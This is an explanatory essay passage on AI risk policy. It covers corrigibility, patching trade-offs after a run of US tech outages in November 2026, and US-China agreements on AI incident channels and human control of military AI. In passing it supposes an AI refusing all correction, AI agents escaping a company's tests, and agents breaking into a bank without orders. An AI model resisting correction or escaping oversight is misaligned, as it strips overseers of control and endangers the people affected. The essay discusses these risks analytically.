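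An AI might also resist misuse on its own. A very capable one that firmly wanted to avoid helping criminals could probably refuse them successfully. But many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or redirect it. A corrigible AI would also accept correction from a thief, unless it could tell the thief from its rightful owner. But an AI that refused all correction would be dangerous if its original goals were wrong.

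They put more hope in laws and institutions, because few of these reduce one danger by increasing the other. Examples include independent risk assessments before release, legal liability for harm, checks on who is buying access to powerful AI, and agreements to slow a race between companies or countries. This is fairly convincing, since an inspector who looks for signs that a model would resist human control can also test its safeguards against criminals. Open weights are an exception. They help independent researchers study safety and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but they also give everyone a chance to misuse the model.

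### Defence has costs too

Fixing software protects against both threats, but it can also break things. In November 2026, several important American systems failed within about a week. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the failures to faster patching and upgrading. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, and ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) give the causes that companies and agencies stated:

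| Failure | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 down for nearly 24 hours | A bug in a July update to networking servers |
| All US flights grounded for over four hours, and more than 9,100 cancelled that day | Work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable, which flooded an older system with data |
| Online delays at Chase and other banks | A "software bug" at Chase |
| Apple's iCloud and other services down | A faulty internal update |
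| Classified network at the National Security Agency disrupted | Maintenance, which Clayton said was related to PHP |

The explanation fits some of these much better than others. The NSA's outage has the clearest link to AI, because researchers had used AI to find old flaws in PHP. The wiring work had nothing to do with patching. Microsoft's bug came from an update that was four months old, so a rush in November can't have introduced it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said each failure had a different cause. Vasant Dhar, a data science professor at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything". The outages are good evidence that changing old systems is risky, but weak evidence that AI's discoveries caused them all.

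The pressure to patch is real, however. Lichtenberg reports that the number of software flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Even if engineers are as careful as before, more patches mean more failures. Suppose each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, an invented figure. A company that installs 200 patches a month has a

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent

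chance of at least one outage that month. With 400 patches the chance is 33 percent.

Waiting is dangerous too, but less so for most flaws than the total suggests. The security company VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. That still leaves time to test many patches properly, though very little once someone has published working attack code. CrowdStrike, another security company, found that 88 percent of the attacks using such code came within 48 hours of its release. One analyst's recount found that the number of flaws needing urgent repair had not grown much. Companies could therefore install a small number of patches quickly and test the rest first.

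A patch works against both people and AI, so a company can pay for it without first deciding which threat is larger. That decision matters more for measures in the other two groups, such as hiring more police or delaying a model for further tests.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The outages also showed how hard it can be to tell an attack from an accident. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, first said on television that AI might have been responsible. According to Matishak, he then told Congress he was "98 percent confident" that foreign adversaries were not responsible. Confusion like this could lead to a dangerous mistake between two nuclear powers, for instance if one mistook a rogue AI agent from the other's laboratory for a deliberate attack.

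At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, hold talks in November on AI's risks and benefits, and improve crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Dario Amodei welcomed the incident channel. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi Jinping as urging safeguards and Donald Trump as resisting curbs on AI.

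Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers far more decisions, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. "Involved" could mean anything from an officer studying each target for an hour to one approving a list of a hundred in a minute.

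The agreement on military decisions mainly addresses AI acting without orders, and only within the armed forces. It does not stop a commander from deliberately using AI to attack a power grid, since a human would be involved. It also does not cover criminals or agents that escape from a company's tests.

The incident channel could help with both threats, depending on what the governments count as an incident. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes wording that refers only to "SI incidents" in the American version (SI, for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI) and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American bank without orders, Beijing could tell Washington and help shut them down. But Beijing could also claim they had acted without orders if its own spies had sent them, so the Americans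 would want evidence, such as the agents' records.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and China declined.
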